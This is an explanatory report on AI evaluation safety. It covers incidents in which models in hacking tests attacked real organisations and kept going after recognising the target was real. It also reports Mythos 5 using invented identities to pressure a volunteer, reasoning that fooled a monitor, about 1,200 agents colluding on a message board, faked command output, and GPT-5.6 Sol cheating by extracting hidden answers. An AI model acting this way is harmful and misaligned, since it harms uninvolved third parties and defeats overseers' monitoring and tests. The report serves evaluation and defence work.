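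One exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get data out of a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a company and checked whether its name was in use. They missed a real domain with the same name because it was not widely known, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model stayed inside the simulation. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

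OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models also broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of an invented target. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same domain.

Anthropic's other two incidents did not depend on that name. In one, its Mythos 5 model published harmful software on a public site, where it stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it, including one at a security company. In the other, an unreleased research model failed to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

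Irregular argues that the name clash shows nothing notable about any model's behaviour, since the real site was easy to break into and the models mistook it for part of the exercise. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It changed its mind after experimenting on the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

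The disagreement matters for future tests because closing the connection is enough only if the environment was the whole problem. If the models were also at fault, a developer can't count on them to stop when another connection is left open.

### The checks that would have caught it

Each stage of the work offered a cheap way to find at least one of the faults:

| Stage | What happened | Simple check |
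|---|---|---|
| Naming the target | Irregular missed a real domain | Look up the exact domain before every run, or use an ending such as .test, which nobody can register |
| Agreeing on the set-up | Anthropic expected no internet access, but the environment had it | Each side writes down the network settings separately, and they compare the two versions |
| Preparing the machines | Nobody noticed the open connection | Try to load a public web page from every machine, and start only if every attempt fails |
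| Trying the exercise | In two of Anthropic's incidents, models had trouble reaching the intended target | Have a person complete the exercise by the intended route |
| Running the model | Nothing stopped the models' connections to outside systems | Block any outside connection and alert the person on duty |
| Reviewing the results | Neither company noticed the attacks | Search the network logs for public addresses |

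A better name check would have prevented only the attacks on that one domain. Trying to load a web page from every machine the model could reach would have exposed the fault behind all of Anthropic's incidents. Testing only the machine where the model starts might miss an open connection further inside the network.

Irregular's tests usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours and involve thousands of simulations, which helps explain why nobody read the records closely. Anthropic's affected runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and Irregular says the trouble usually began late, after hundreds of steps. But a connection test takes minutes, so even a 48-hour deadline leaves time for one. A developer that wants results in two days should accept that its vendor can do only quick checks, and insist on the most useful ones.

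### Who knew, and when

Irregular, which ran the environment, learned of the problem from its customer Anthropic. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which its models escaped from one of its own tests and got into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, where it found the problem. Irregular then alerted other developers.

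Meta confirmed its case in the first week of August, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Party | How it learned of the problem | When it told the public |
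|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Irregular | From Anthropic, 27 July | 14 August |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | By 7 August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | A further search, August | 9 September |

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic only began contacting the organisations the models had attacked on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

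Anthropic gave the clearest numbers. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, led to attacks on three organisations. But its search had missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. This raised the total to seven runs, although the seventh was not among the 141,006 reviewed.

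Irregular describes all the public disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and its descriptions support this. Irregular could fairly say that the same kind of mistake, an open connection, caused them all, but it is much harder to see how they could have come from one scenario.

Irregular has also not said how many incidents there were in total. It says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't work out a count without knowing the number of simulations. A million simulations, for example, could mean anything up to 99 incidents. Readers can't add up the developers' figures either, because some of their models attacked the same site. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's post to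 14 August and cites Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who called the post heavy on "marketing spin" and complained that its ambiguous wording made several break-ins sound like one.

The order of events supports part of that complaint. On 7 August, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether any other customers were affected. If it told every developer in late July, as Constantin reports, it already knew about Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have given the number of customers without naming them. Irregular also wrote in its summary that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks.

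### When internet access was intended

AISI had a different problem in July 2026. It gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the models could attack and some systems they couldn't. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the institute's technical report that AISI had not told the models what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

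AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 such actions by AISI's count. Nine of these runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

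The runs also affected one another. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's model had left publicly accessible, and one model posted messages online offering to work with others on the same exercise.

Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but that this only partly explains the behaviour, because a model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

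The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. They caught the activity through the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Even so, they detected it much faster than in Irregular's tests, where months passed before anyone noticed. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, and both had told the public by the next day.

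### Finding six runs among 141,006

Reading a few records at random would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's incidents. If a reviewer picks n of the 141,006 runs, the chance that at least one of the six is among them is approximately:

1 − (1 − n / 141,006)^6

For 1,000 runs, this is about 4.2%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. At an hour each, those would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

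Even then, the reviewer would probably miss at least one victim. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, and a single run affected each of the other two. A sample of 55,400 has about a 13% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents.

Software can check every run, but it must be set up to look for the right thing. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, because hacking is the assignment. Even a better tool that wrongly flagged only 1% of normal runs would have produced 1,410 false alarms along with Anthropic's six real cases.

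For an offline test, it is simpler to check where the connections go. There should be none to the public internet, so a single one is enough to justify stopping the run, even if the model's purpose was innocent. The firm should record these connections at the edge of the network, where the model can't alter the log.

Anthropic's later search began in a similar way. Software searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Having a developer's own model judge its predecessors is not ideal, but people could not have read 9.2 million records.

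A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the records of its first three incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

People still have to investigate the alarms, and a record of a day's activity is hard to follow. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators choose which parts of a long record to examine and check their interpretation against the original.

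### Realism and containment

Irregular and AISI both have a good argument for allowing internet access during tests. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and study their targets, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A developer could then release the model with weak safeguards.

The people at risk from an online test have not agreed to take part. The volunteer who refused the malicious code was unknowingly doing containment work that was AISI's responsibility. Irregular's customers also took this risk, but without the benefit of a more realistic test, because they believed the models were offline and would have interpreted the results accordingly.

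The firm can keep much of a test's realism without giving the model an open internet connection. It can install common tools in advance and keep a local copy of the public software libraries that programmers use. If the model still needs something from outside, the firm can route its requests through a gateway that permits only certain sites. But sites where people download code often let them upload it too, so the gateway also has to restrict what the model can do on the permitted sites.

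A copy of the internet will always be incomplete. The firm can find out how much this matters by logging every request it blocks. If a model fails after requesting a tool the test didn't provide, staff can add the tool and run the test again. If it fails without requesting anything, the missing connection probably wasn't the reason. An open connection is then a last resort for questions that staff can't answer using a copy, and somebody should watch the model the whole time it is online.

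Clear instructions help, but they can't replace a technical barrier, because an instruction that is enough for one model may fail with another. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a later Anthropic test, stating the environment's rules reduced models' attempts to overstep them. But Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when AISI investigated its July incident further, Mythos 5 often continued the attack even after being told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

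### What has changed since

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and was able to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

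The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for AI training and testing on 16 October. (NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI, is now called CAISSI.) The agencies recommend limiting network access to an approved list of destinations and testing the controls before relying on them. They also recommend that, after an incident, operators confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown systems work before restarting a model. If Irregular had tested its controls before relying on them, it would probably have found the open connection.

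Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, published on a government cyber security site. The guidance recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The US practices are voluntary and the Australian document is only guidance, so a developer that wants a vendor to follow either one should write the relevant parts into the contract.

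METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period when they occurred. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. On 5 November, METR published a report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but this was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by late November. It has also examined its own tests, and reported in August that a first scan had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

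Irregular promised in August to publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely, but it does not seem to have appeared. The company says it has fixed the faults and added safeguards. A developer can check the most important repair by asking for access to the test machines and trying to load a web page from each one.

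## Judging what an outside evaluator's report proves

Most people who rely on a test can't log in to the machines it ran on. They have only the evaluator's report, and six questions can help them decide how much it proves:

1. Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and did the developer release that version?
2. What access did the evaluator have to the model and to information about it, and for how long?
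3. Who paid for the work?
4. Who could edit the report or stop its publication?
5. What did the evaluator observe directly, and what did it take on the developer's word?
6. Can anyone else repeat the test?

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the details matter. METR (2026) tested the final version and another without guardrails, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

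| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. The summary "outside evaluator finds no critical capability" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the evaluator's main test was inconclusive.

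### What an evaluator can find at each level of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort evaluators' access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read replies and reasoning, switch safety filters off, and use a version not trained to refuse | Broad topics in the training data, the safeguards, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
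| AL2 | Train a copy on the evaluator's own data and see how likely the model was to choose other words | Detailed methods of its own tests and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The code doesn't list what each requires, so they match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to the more innovative option. This is their own interpretation, and they had to infer current practice from public documents. The 20 business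 days come from the code itself, which treats that as enough for most evaluations.

Suppose an evaluator with AL1 access gives a model 200 hacking tasks, the model solves none, and the evaluator reports "no problem found". The model may be unable to hack, or it may have recognised the test and held back. An evaluator with AL2 access can train a copy of the model on a few hundred solved examples and repeat the test. If the copy solves 60 tasks after so little training, the original probably had much of the skill already. If the copy still solves none, "no problem found" is much stronger evidence that the model can't hack.

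AL2 also helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 10,000 times, an evaluator who asks 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing only refusals. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of the words the model didn't choose may notice that agreement was possible.

Even an evaluation at AL2 can miss behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. The evaluator would have a better chance of finding it at AL3, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator appeared to have tried AL3 methods on a closed commercial model.

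Many evaluators have had less than the 20 days AL1 requires. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the developer may keep changing the model during a 20-day test, so the evaluator should rerun its most important tests on the final version.

### Who paid, and who could stop publication

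METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but accepts free use of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 15 evaluation reports on its list, METR wrote 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out different terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but a firm that got half its income from OpenAI would still have a reason to avoid offending it, so a reader should ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer. Refusing all paid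 work isn't a general solution, because it would leave testing to governments and charities with rich donors.

An unpaid evaluator also needs the developer to invite it back. METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from letting outsiders investigate. These concerns affected some of the wording and redactions in its August report on the attack on Hugging Face, although METR stands by the conclusions.

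For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also worked under this approval rule when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

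None of METR's published accounts suggests that OpenAI used this right to suppress a finding, but readers wouldn't know if a developer did. If a developer commissions ten reports and blocks the two worst, the eight published reports can all be honest and still give a false impression. To prevent this, the contract could require the developer to announce each evaluation when it starts, and could let the evaluator disclose that the developer had blocked a report.

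### What METR took on OpenAI's word about GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR evaluated whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create such a risk, either by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate beyond human control.

Some of METR's evidence came from its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

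A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to leave things out of it. If OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 whenever its reasoning mentioned deceiving a tester, the model might have learned to deceive without mentioning it. METR could not watch GPT-5's training, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

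Those answers were attestations. OpenAI had a reason to answer truthfully, since a former employee could expose a lie. But an honest answer can still be wrong if the person filling in the checklist doesn't know what another team did. METR could have verified some of the answers by asking to see, for example, the rules used to score the model's reasoning during training.

The wording of an assurance also matters. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator that gets only this assurance can't tell whether the internal results closely matched its own or were merely consistent with them.

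### What METR saw of the Hugging Face attack

METR had far more to examine when it investigated the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days in OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

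They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of the agents had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents were trying to cheat on the test, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how it was scored.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough of the evidence. OpenAI first supplied records of about 285 agents, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. METR took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for their senders in the records. It found only three of the senders, and OpenAI found six after a more careful search. If the records had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of finding six or fewer would have been about three in a million. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, which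 suggested the records covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then provided 1,196 records, many of them new. METR repeated its check and estimated that it now had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If METR had published after its first visit, as originally planned, it would have missed most of the attack.

The final report makes it fairly easy to separate what METR observed from what it didn't:

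| METR examined | METR took on OpenAI's word | METR could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited reasoning in about 1,300 records | That OpenAI had removed nothing from those records, though METR saw no sign that it had | The main model in action, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
| About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | That a system reset on 6 July had erased earlier messages | The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July |
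| The agents' methods for faking records | That METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate |

The records were not fully reliable, because agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of them. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

METR's analysis also had a serious weakness. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to read most of them. It made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' account of events, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Checking its work with another company's model would have helped, but OpenAI would have had to give that model access to its confidential records.

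METR stated on the cover that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also marked paraphrased reasoning with curly brackets, because OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations. Other evaluators could easily copy both practices.

OpenAI chose the investigation's scope, and some critics think it left out too much. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important. OpenAI replied that the collaboration had set an important precedent.

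OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the incident, and OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so METR's investigation can't support OpenAI's account of the repairs.

### Checking a red-team finding

A red-team finding often consists of a prompt, the model's reply and a label such as "critical". The developer should first check that the exchange happened as reported. A tester who earns a bonus for each success has a reason to edit a reply, but the developer can compare the reported reply with its own server logs.

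The next step is to repeat the attack. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Someone other than the tester should run it perhaps 20 times, in new conversations and on the same version. An attack that works 18 times is clearly reliable. One that works only once in 20 still matters if retrying is free, because somebody who tries it 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success:

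1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The developer should grade severity separately from reliability. A prompt that produces a rude joke every time is a minor problem, while one that occasionally produces part of a nerve agent recipe may be serious. Graders should consider how much harm the reply could help someone do, how much it adds to what a search engine would find, and how much skill the user would still need. Two people should grade each finding without seeing the tester's label.

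Some early studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this exaggerated the danger, because many of the replies were vague or useless. Its test contains 313 forbidden requests. A refusal scores zero, and a grader rates any other reply from one to five for how specific and how convincing it is:

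score = (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A detailed, confident recipe would therefore get the full score of 1 even if it contained a mistake that made it useless.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether jailbroken models gave correct answers. The researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An attack can apparently get a model to answer while making it much less competent.

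Those experiments can't establish whether a particular chemical recipe works, so the developer needs a chemist to judge that. The chemist should read the dangerous-looking replies mixed with others that contain known mistakes, without being told which are which. Nobody should test a weapon recipe by following it, so some doubt will remain. Even a wrong recipe proves that the safeguards failed, and if the developer doesn't fix them, the next model may give a correct one.

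### Why 300 failed attacks prove so little

Suppose testers attack a model 300 times and fail every time. The calculation used in the provenance audit would put the success rate below about 1%, but that limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same pool. If all 300 attacks were typed in English, the testers have learned little about attacks hidden in an image.

A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring anyway. If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 22% chance that 300 attacks will all fail, but someone who makes 1,000 has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker also learns from near misses, so later attempts should be better.

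Attackers can also share a successful method. Before the main break-in at Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers, participation rose rapidly to more than 90%. A test of 300 agents working alone would not have revealed what they could do together.

A report should describe the testers' effort and methods as well as the number of attempts. "Two specialists who knew how the filter worked each spent 80 hours trying to defeat it and failed" is more useful than "300 attempts failed". The fuller description still doesn't prove the filter is safe, but it gives the reader some idea of the effort and methods an attacker would have to improve on.

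### A study of an unnamed company

In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper, based on 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US company, reported that an AI tool helped researchers discover 44% more new materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. Two well-known MIT economists publicly praised the work.

A computer scientist with experience in materials research later questioned the paper, and the economists took his concerns to MIT. In May 2025, after an internal review, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site hosting it and from the journal considering it. MIT has not published its review, citing student privacy, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

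A company may have a good reason to stay anonymous in public, but that needn't prevent a confidential check. Reviewers could have asked for:

- the company's name, in confidence
- the signed agreement that let the student use its data
- confirmation from a research director, whom they contacted through the company's public switchboard
- the university's ethics approval for studying the employees
- a chance for one independent person to examine the original files

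A fake company would probably have failed the third check. If the company was real but the data were fake, the last check would have been more useful, especially if the company supplied the files directly.

The same checks work when a safety report relies on "a major customer" or "a leading AI developer". If the evaluator can't name the source, it should name the independent person who confirmed it.

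### Security concerns and proposed standards

Developers have real reasons to limit access. The word probabilities that make AL2 useful can also help someone work out a model's size and design. Notes on how to defeat a safety filter could help criminals if they leaked. Like a labelling vendor, an evaluator may accidentally carry one developer's secrets to another. Supervising a month of outside testing takes staff time just before a release, when a developer has least to spare. METR itself thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential information.

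Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, argues that outsiders inspect nuclear and aviation systems despite similar concerns about intellectual property. Her comparison shows that outside inspection is compatible with secrecy, but inspectors in those industries usually have legal powers that METR lacks.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the UK defence think tank RUSI, suggests a more precise way to manage the risks. It defines seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. It rates the risk in each category for six kinds of access and assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, if the main worry is that a former evaluator could still log in, the developer can issue an account that expires instead of refusing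 access. Google supported the project, and a company that wants to refuse access could quote the list of dangers. But the framework makes a blanket refusal harder to defend, because others can ask the developer which risk it means and why the suggested measure isn't enough.

Standards for evaluators are at an earlier stage. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to test what the evaluator claims to test. To protect independence, a contract should also set a fixed fee, require public disclosure of the evaluator's other income from the developer, and guarantee the right to publish disagreements about the conclusions. None of these terms would expose confidential technology.

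In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they begin, record every change to their prompts, and compare automated grades with human ones on a sample. This should make routine tests easier to repeat. But the guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so METR couldn't have used it to decide which of its three time horizons to believe.

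### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, with access to its internal systems. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial of this arrangement between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The trial was separate from the Hugging Face investigation, although the dates overlapped.

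The researchers could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI had staff accompany them and lent them computers that never left the building. These precautions make it harder for evaluators to take secrets to a rival, which companies fear.

With this access, the researchers could check how OpenAI monitors its own agents, which an evaluator sending prompts from outside could not do. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they announced the results on 22 October.

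The public learned less from this trial than from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and this time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of a gap in its monitoring could help an agent avoid detection. That reason is much weaker once the gap is closed. OpenAI could invite the evaluators back to test each fix, then let them publish the original finding with the retest result.

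METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not run the main model or analyse its training data, so it could describe what the agents did but not how training had led them to do it.

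## What happens when a supplier fails, and who answers for it

A developer has to act on the day it discovers that a supplier's material is false, stolen or unsafe, even though it may not learn for months why the supplier failed. It should stop accepting the material, preserve the records, find everything that used the material, notify the people affected, repair the damage and publish an account of what happened.

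### The first days

Stopping intake means blocking the supplier's files in software, because staff on other teams may not hear the news for days. The block should also cover files that have arrived but not yet been used.

The developer then needs to copy the deliveries, checksums, messages and work records before anyone changes or deletes them. These first two steps can conflict. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan data worker, identified as Grace, who labelled material for Meta at the vendor Sama. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that workers were viewing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Grace says that Meta had emptied the workers' task queues by about midnight. Emptying a queue stops the work, but the queue is also evidence of what the workers had to watch, so a developer should copy it first. Grace also says that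 managers looked for the people who had talked to the journalists and threatened them, which would discourage anyone from reporting the next problem.

The third step is to list every dataset, model and report that used the material. This takes the longest, so the developer should start notifying people before the list is complete. Workers need to know if someone has stolen their identity documents, and other companies need to know if they bought a model trained on the material. Regulators may also set a deadline. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours from discovery to report a safety incident. The law firm Cravath (2026) put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most bad batches of labels wouldn't count as safety incidents. But if one did, and the vendor took the two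 days its contract allowed to tell the developer, the state might not hear until five days after the vendor found out.

The right fix depends on how the supplier failed. If hackers copied a vendor's files, the labels may still be good, and the developer can check that nobody altered them by comparing their checksums with those recorded at delivery. The developer should stop relying on any secret test questions the vendor held, because a rival may now have them. Fabricated labels need a different fix, because they may already have affected a model trained on them.

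### Why the third step is the hardest

Suppose a developer discovers that a vendor's workers copied 8,000 of its 100,000 preference labels from a chatbot. If every label has a vendor code, the developer can delete the 8,000 in minutes. But by then it has already trained a reward model on them, and a second model has learned from the reward model's scores on millions of replies.

During training, each label slightly changes many of the numbers inside a model, and the size and direction of those changes depend on the labels that came before. The developer therefore can't find the 8,000 labels in the trained reward model and delete them.

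Even a minority of labels can reverse a preference. Suppose the bad vendor supplied 30% of the labels on one kind of question. Its workers chose reply A 20% of the time, while everyone else chose A 60% of the time. The share of all labels favouring A is:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

Under the formula for reward models, A's score minus B's settles at ln(0.48 / 0.52) ≈ −0.08. Without the bad vendor, the difference would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model therefore scores B slightly higher than A when it should score A higher, and it steers the chatbot towards B.

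The chatbot may then pass the fault on. Developers often train new models on answers from older ones, or use an older model to grade a new one. Each use needs its own record:

| Where the bad labels went | Record that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Vendor code on each label | Delete the labels |
| A reward model | List of datasets used in each training run | Train it again without them |
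| A chatbot | Version of the reward model that scored its replies | Return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the later training |
| Training data written by that chatbot | Version of the model that wrote each answer | Delete the answers, then check every model trained on them |
| Test scores and safety reports | Versions of the model, test and grader | Run the tests again or withdraw the result |

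If the developer didn't keep these records at the time, its staff have to search old logs and ask colleagues what they remember. Someone may have merged the vendor's file with others, renamed the result and since left the company.

A model on the list may not have been harmed by the bad labels. The easiest test is to retrain the reward model without those labels and compare how the two versions rank the same pairs of replies. Because training is partly random, even reward models trained on identical data can rank replies differently, so the developer should train several of each version.

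A developer that looks only at the total number of disagreements between models could miss damage concentrated in one dangerous subject. Suppose models trained on the same labels disagree on 400 of 10,000 pairs, or 4%, while models trained with and without the vendor's labels disagree on 450, or 4.5%. If 300 of the pairs concern medicines, and disagreements on those rise from 12 to 60, medicines account for 48 of the 50 additional disagreements.

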